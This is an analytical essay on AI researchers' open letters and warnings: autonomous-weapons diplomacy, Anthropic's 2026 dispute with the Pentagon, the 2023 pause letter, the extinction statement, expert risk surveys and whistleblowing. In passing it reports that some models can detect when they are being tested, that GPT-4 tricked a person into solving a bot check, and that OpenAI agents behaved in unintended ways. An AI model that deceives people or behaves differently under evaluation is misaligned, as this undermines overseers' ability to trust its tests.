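The second reply matters more than it may seem. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong people in 10% of them, while machines are wrong only 5% of the time but are so cheap and safe to use that the army orders 400. The wrongful strikes double, from 10 to 20. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on either error rate.)

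Other critics object to autonomous weapons regardless of how accurate they are. When a UN committee voted on the subject in November 2023, Egypt's representative argued that an algorithm must never be in full control of a decision to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

The last objection is that the countries most able to build these weapons don't want a ban. Other countries could write a treaty without them, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave it. Such a treaty can change what many countries do, but it is less likely to restrain governments that feel threatened.

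### The UN talks in 2026

No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, and large majorities have voted for those on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the first two passed by 152 to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. But these resolutions aren't binding, and it can be hard to tell which countries support a ban. The 2018 pledge lists China among 30 countries that had endorsed one, yet China abstained in the committee vote of November 2023. The United States has moved towards open opposition. In December 2025 it was one of five countries to vote against a resolution that only set up informal discussions of military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

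The 128 members of the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November.

UN talks did not produce the limits on autonomous weapons that AI researchers asked for. Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument". The expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

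The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year. The members had never before agreed to draft an agreement of any kind, but the countries that blocked a binding one in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

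In 2015 the signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, and they were about right. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used a few times, but not yet widely. Partly autonomous weapons are regularly used in Ukraine. Ukraine was nevertheless among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

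### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats discussed a treaty, Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

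On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The label would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, even though using the Act would imply that it is essential.

Anthropic refused, though its position was milder than that of the 2018 pledge, whose signers thought a machine should never decide to kill. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and objected only that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them safely. He had offered to help make it more reliable. Anthropic's limits also left the military a great deal of freedom.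 A month later, the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

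Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also shows that the company could have enforced little, because its limits were purely contractual and it couldn't see how the department used Claude. If the supplier can't tell whether its model is helping to run an autonomous weapon, a foreign inspector would find it even harder.

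Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority held that the question under that law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

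That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The ruling also allows such a ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The designation remains in force, though other federal agencies may still use Claude.

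### Letters from employees at other companies

The dispute put pressure on Anthropic's competitors, since the Pentagon could turn to them instead. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses. They thought the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. In late February, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and about half anonymous. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

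Sam Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Hvylya, which relays a report in The Atlantic, he was negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon while he made such statements, and announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI had wanted to enforce its limits partly through technical measures, such as keeping its models in the cloud and off the weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal.

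Google's employees tried again in April. More than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they were concerned that harmful uses could occur on classified networks without employees' knowledge. They asked for more than Anthropic had because they didn't trust a limit that nobody at Google could check.

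Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a failed internal attempt to stop the deal. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had also resigned over the company's military contracts. Google DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge, and whether it has kept its promise depends on what the Pentagon does with Google's models and whether selling them counts as support.

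## Why did researchers call for a six-month pause in 2023, and what came of it?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March and became public on 29 March. AI researchers had already signed requests for more research, a set of principles and a ban on one kind of weapon, and some of them were now asking a few companies to stop training their next models.

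### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, the institute said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

Labs could still sell and improve the models they had. Developers whose best models were weaker than GPT-4 could also keep training better ones, up to GPT-4's level, so the request mainly affected OpenAI and its closest competitors.

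The labs were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody can yet meet for a frontier model. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, label synthetic media and establish who is liable for harm caused by AI.

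The drafters justified all this by saying that labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. On 31 March, the institute published answers to common questions, adding that the labs probably wanted a pause themselves but felt pressure to keep up with one another. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. That would work if the labs were in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause as long as the others do too.

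The letter also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for leading developers to get independent review before training and to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter said "That point is now," though OpenAI hadn't explained how anyone would recognise it.

The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. By 31 March, the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Two of the executives ran AI companies, according to Fortune (2023): Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Neither company had a rival to GPT-4, so a pause would have done them little harm.

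The institute also explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before the agreed publication time, and that people had maliciously added false signatures, such as those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, before staff were ready to check them.

### What did the signatories believe?

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The group included computer scientists, law professors, company heads and retired academics on five continents.

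Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text.

They signed because they wanted somebody to pay attention:

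- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had already slowed down, though he admitted that it was impossible to know.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
- **The public.** Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

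Their fears also differed from the drafters'. A few worried mainly about extinction, including the software engineer James Koppel, who said people shouldn't build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Most talked about harms they could already see or expected soon, such as voice-cloning fraud, propaganda, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. Winfield was angry about the treatment of badly paid workers who filter disturbing content. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the letter raised the same problem, so some signatories had a good deal in common with the letter's fiercest critics.

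The contributors all believed AI was moving too fast, and none fully trusted the free market with it.

The sample is small and skewed. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, MIT is heavily overrepresented, and the institute had personally approached many of the early signatories. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the 30,000 later signatories expected a pause. But even a few people like Vardi are enough to show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting the pause.

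Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he, too, hadn't expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. When the letter came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that a six-month pause would have very little effect on the pace of progress, and that the request mattered almost entirely as a symbol and as groundwork for later cooperation.

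Asking for something you don't expect to get isn't dishonest. But because much of the argument that followed was about whether a pause could work, the letter's more achievable requests, such as audits and liability, got less attention than they deserved.

### Objections to a pause

#### Which systems did it cover?

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" doesn't define how to measure power. Sam Altman complained that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The institute replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.

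That's workable, but OpenAI hadn't published how much computation GPT-4 took, so its competitors couldn't have known what the limit was. A fixed limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after six months a training run at the limit would produce a model as good as one that used to need 1.4 times the limit.

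*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI, avoids the problem by basing pauses on tests for dangerous capabilities rather than on a comparison with GPT-4. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only after analysing the danger and taking precautions. The proposal depends on reliable tests, but by 2026 some models could detect when they were being tested.

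#### How would anyone check?

The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but didn't describe how to verify one. In 2023 no outsider could see what OpenAI or Google was training. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide, but companies also use the same chips to run models for customers, so a busy data centre doesn't prove that a model is being trained there.

Even a company that observed the pause could have reduced its effect by spending the six months collecting data, running small experiments and preparing its code, then starting a better training run on the first day after the pause. This would have been allowed, because the pause proposed in the letter explicitly didn't cover AI development in general.

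The institute pointed to biology as a precedent. In the 1970s, scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. They did this without inspectors, but most of them weren't selling anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* applies this point to the 2026 proposals, arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

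#### Would rivals catch up?

The institute answered that six months isn't long enough for a competitor to catch up. That depends partly on how far behind the competitor is. One that ignored the pause and started a year behind would still be six months behind at the end, but one that started three months behind would be ahead.

The bigger difficulty is that the institute also admitted the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would create the political will to finish them afterwards. Anyone who wanted the measures in place before training resumed was in effect asking for a longer pause, to which the reassurance about rivals no longer applied.

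Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected to long pauses. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published that September, Belrose (2023) argued that governments probably couldn't establish a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals. If they could, she thought, enforcing it would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. A commenter on the essay replied that she had assumed, without showing, that countries couldn't agree on arms control for something they considered a threat to human existence. Her fear of tyranny applies much less to the letter's first request, a voluntary six-month pause by a few companies.

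#### Would progress jump afterwards?

During a pause, chip makers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. Companies could then use all the new chips and methods at once when the pause ended. If the largest training run normally doubles in size every six months, the first run after a six-month pause would be four times as large as the last one before it, instead of twice as large. After a two-year pause, it would be 32 times as large.

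So the objection is weak against a short pause and much stronger against a long one. Even after a two-year pause, companies would end up no further ahead than if they had never stopped, but they would have skipped the models in between and lost the chance to find faults in weaker systems first. The calculation also assumes that they would keep buying chips at the same rate with nothing big to train, which seems doubtful.

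Some defenders of the letter answered that a pause shouldn't end until developers could show it was safe to continue. That deals with the jump, but it leaves the pause with no fixed end. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. He distinguished short-lived moratoriums, such as the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, from those that later became permanent bans.

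I think the main weakness in the case for the letter was that its defenders couldn't answer both objections with the same pause. Their answer about rivals depended on the pause being short, while their answer about the jump depended on it lasting until AI was safe.

#### Did the letter credit the models with too much?

The letter described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Critics such as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought the letter spread the industry's hype and presented science-fiction scenarios as real dangers.

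The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would come, but argued that current systems were worrying anyway. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for finding medicines could be used to design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, when prompted, could trick a person into solving an online test meant to keep out bots.

The critics were mostly right about GPT-4, which couldn't do a day's work without supervision. But the letter's most alarming questions were about minds that "might eventually" outnumber and outsmart people, and that prospect looks less like science fiction now than it did in 2023.

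### Was 2023 too early to learn anything?

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress but stood by his refusal to support a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

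Amodei had already said on a podcast in October 2023 that he felt some sympathy for the idea of a pause but that it didn't make much sense to him. Belrose had also anticipated his argument. She wrote that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theoretical work achieved very little. But during a pause in 2023, researchers would have had a capable model to study, GPT-4.

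Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the bacteria comparison, but there are at least two things to say against it.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told US senators about Anthropic's research on making AI safer, including constitutional AI, a method of training a system to follow a written set of principles (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He could fairly answer the call for a pause by saying that Anthropic did this work without one.

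The letter's signatories asked for protocols, auditors, regulators and liability rules, not six months of alignment experiments. People can work on those whether or not the models are good at deception. Amodei now wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company and common safety standards, which is close to what the letter proposed. If companies had started in 2023, they would have had three years' practice by the time of the Hugging Face incident.

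If a pause had delayed every later model by six months, the models of mid-2026 would have arrived at the end of 2026. Legislators and auditors would have had six more months to prepare for them, but alignment researchers would have had no extra time with the models themselves. Amodei's objection is therefore much stronger against a pause for alignment research than against a pause for building institutions. He could reasonably reply that governments might not have used the extra time, because they became alarmed only after seeing how the later models behaved.

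Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote in an online discussion that he would prefer an international pause in two years to an immediate one, but he accepted that arguing about the exact timing could make any pause less likely. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time for safety work at each stage of AI development. By that standard, 2023 turned out fairly well, since the models that followed GPT-4 over the next year didn't cause a catastrophe, though nobody could have been sure of that in March 2023.

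Amodei also has a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that he found a slowdown necessary when Anthropic was winning, and that his proposals all benefit the company. That is a reason to read the proposals carefully, but it doesn't explain Amodei's view of 2023 very well, because a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and given Anthropic time to catch up.

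### What the companies did

No frontier company paused in response to the letter. Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom" and not the executives' indifference.

OpenAI may have come closer to pausing than it seemed. In April 2023, Altman said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. But this wasn't the pause the letter called for, because nobody outside OpenAI could check what else it was training, and the company didn't use the time to agree on protocols with its competitors.

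Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter came out. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everybody to stop and still compete when they don't. But Musk started a new competitor rather than continuing with an existing one, and in most versions of Armstrong's model an additional competitor makes the race more dangerous. A pause would also have helped a newcomer that was far behind GPT-4.

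Musk now runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, and in September 2026 he responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. By then OpenAI had paused training of its own model GPT-6 Astra after its agents behaved in ways the company didn't intend. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, and OpenAI decided on it alone, more than three years after the letter.

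### Did the letter or ChatGPT move governments?

Governments took several steps on AI in the months after the letter. The US Senate held hearings, and the witnesses in July 2023 included Bengio and Russell, who had advised on the letter's text. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. That month, Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test models and study their risks.

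Most of this would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and by March millions of people, including legislators, had tried it. GPT-4, released only a few months after ChatGPT, was visibly better. Some of the official work had also begun before the letter. UNESCO, for example, already had ethical principles for AI, and the institute itself claims that UNESCO used the letter to urge its members to adopt them faster.

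In the week the letter came out, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. Ian Hogarth, another signatory, went on to chair the British government's AI taskforce, which became its safety institute. These supporters gained influence, but not necessarily because of the letter, since both were already working on AI and might have done the same things without it.

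The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the one-sentence extinction statement that followed two months later.

Comparing the letter's requests with what governments did can help show its influence. Many people besides the letter's signatories were proposing safety institutes and more public money for research. The request to track large amounts of computing power was less obvious, and President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above a set size. This fits the letter's request, although other researchers had suggested similar thresholds. No government imposed a pause, which was the request that set the letter apart.

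I suspect that ChatGPT made governments act on AI in 2023, and that the letter had more effect on what they discussed. A popular chatbot raises questions about privacy, cheating at school and jobs, but it doesn't by itself lead legislators to ask whether companies should be free to train the next model. After the letter came out in March 2023, that question was much harder to dismiss as eccentric.

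## Why do people who build AI sign warnings about it?

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023. Two months later, they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to develop AI. The day the statement was released, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

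### A sentence with no reasons and no remedy

The Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023, is 22 words long. It gives no reasons, so people who feared different disasters could all sign it. Proposing a remedy would have divided them, since licences, treaties and pauses all have different opponents.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war hints at a remedy, because governments deal with both through treaties, inspections and public money. But the signatories didn't claim that the three dangers are equally likely, and "global priority" implies no particular budget or deadline, so a company's chief executive could sign and change nothing. Because signing required so little, we can tell little from the signatures alone about why people signed.

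### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere worry, with a belief that a careful builder is better than a careless one | Leaders gave the same warning before they had anything to sell, are no calmer in private, and accept rules that cost their own company money |
| A wish for rules that bind rivals | Companies support rules that fall hardest on newcomers and oppose rules that fall on themselves |
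| Publicity | Warnings get louder when a company is raising money, and insiders are calmer in private |
| Protection from liability | Companies avoid admitting danger in public but welcome official standards they can claim to have met |
| Employees' conscience | Staff speak up at their own expense and criticise their employer too |

One person can have several of these motives, and a selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. Companies that sell nicotine gum, for example, profit from true warnings about cigarettes.

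Some signatories warned about AI before they had an AI product to advertise, which counts against publicity as the whole explanation. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also signed the 2023 sentence, called AI his number one risk for the century.

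The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that no leaders of Meta had signed. If the aim was to make chatbots look powerful, Meta had as much to gain as anyone. Its absence fits the explanation about rivals better, because Meta was sharing its models' weights with outsiders and strict rules might have stopped it. A simpler explanation is that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, didn't believe in the danger. The explanation about rivals also fits poorly with the signature of Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, released open models too.

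### Is a careful builder better than a careless one?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said of the company, "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Coxon thought this reasoning was a "hubristic gamble", but it explains how someone can sincerely fear a technology and still build it.

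Suppose a careless company would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence first, and a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20%.

That assumes the newcomer doesn't affect anyone else's behaviour. If an extra competitor makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 45% and 15%, the overall risk is 30% again and the careful company hasn't reduced it. (All these numbers are invented.) This seems a serious possibility, because in most versions of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, an extra team makes everyone less safe.

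Any founder can also make this argument. Anthropic's founders presented their company as more responsible than OpenAI, which they had left in 2021, and Musk could say the same of xAI. Each founder may have been sincere, but they can't all have been right that their own company was the most careful.

### What do researchers with less to gain think?

If the leaders of AI companies had invented the risk to sell products, researchers elsewhere probably wouldn't share their worry. The best evidence on whether they do is old. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a survey from autumn 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement. They invited about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

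Each participant answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

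A median of 5% means that at least half of the participants answered 5% or less. The mean answers are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. "Disempowerment" also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so 5% is not the researchers' estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

The second row shows how rough these numbers are. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the answers. Grace and her co-authors also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events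 gave much lower estimates.

#### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Some critics thought the result overstated the risk, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* shows. Low participation is an obvious weakness. On a broader question put to every participant, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered less than 5%, the share among all those invited would be only about 9%.

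That extreme case is unlikely. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and not risk, that participants were paid, and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Stronger evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, since they had no obvious reason to take part in order to spread alarm. The median was at least 5% in both industry and academia.

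But the same result makes the number less useful as a forecast, because someone who can't remember thinking about a subject is guessing, even with a doctorate in machine learning. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it.

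The 2023 survey also helps explain why people build something they fear. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Many of them presumably see no contradiction in working on a technology that they think will probably help people but might kill them. Participants also disagreed about whether to slow down. Over the next five years, 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster and the rest preferred the existing speed.

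#### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but in late 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 one, but its response rate was only 4%.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI paper authors online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped.

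These answers are categories, not probabilities, so they have no median to compare with the 5% from 2023. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and people who answer online questionnaires are rarely a random sample. Most participants also thought the major dangers lay in how people might use AI rather than in AI escaping control, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

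Researchers still use the 2023 survey as a benchmark because they have nothing better. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models the survey's first question, to which their median answer was 10%. This isn't independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing that probably included reports of the survey.

The surveys make it hard to believe that companies invented the worry, though they don't establish how dangerous AI is. Executives who signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 were endorsing a concern that a large share of AI researchers took seriously.

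### What did the companies ask legislators for?

A signature is free, but a law can cost a company money, so lobbying is a better test of what its leaders want.

Two weeks before the one-sentence statement, Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable AI models and that the rules shouldn't burden small start-ups. Soon afterwards, documents revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that would have brought stricter duties. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

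In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for certain catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

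The explanation about rivals fits only part of this record. OpenAI, Google and Meta did oppose a bill that would have applied mainly to large developers like themselves. But a company that wanted to use safety rules against newcomers would presumably have asked for the bill to cover smaller developers too, and OpenAI argued instead that Congress, not a state, should regulate such risks. However, a company that sincerely considered preventing extinction a global priority might have accepted an imperfect law, particularly when Congress had passed nothing. OpenAI's record looks most like that of an ordinary business that supports regulation in general but resists specific rules. Anthropic's record is more consistent with its warnings, though it also tried to weaken the bill.

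This shows that Altman's signature was a poor guide to what his company would accept, but it doesn't prove that he was lying when he signed. People who believe in climate change still fly, and a chief executive has to consider investors and competitors.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Employees know things that the public doesn't, but whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories wasn't illegal. Six signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

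They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money an employee had already earned.
2. Employees could report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former staff could discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

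The first request came from the experience of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left earlier that year, risking the loss of about $2 million in shares. After the press reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and Kokotajlo kept his shares, so the company had partly met the first request before the letter came out.

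A California law in force since January 2026 partly enacts the second request. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It doesn't give employees a general right to go to the press, which the signatories wanted as a last resort. That right is the hardest request for a company to grant, because an employee could mistake a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail for something the public needs to know.

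### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay six before they own any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still has a financial interest in OpenAI, where he owns shares, but a post accusing the company of recklessness is unlikely to have been meant to promote it.

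Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. Whistleblower laws would do little to protect someone in his position, because he was giving an opinion about where the race was heading, not reporting wrongdoing. A non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's old one, however, could have silenced him.

Coxon's most useful testimony is that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear privately. If the warnings were publicity, insiders should sound calmer in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of his former colleagues who agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning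 superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

This is fairly strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but not that the 10% figure is right. Safety researchers chose their jobs because they were worried, and senior staff usually own more shares and see more of the unreleased models. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, said the same month that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

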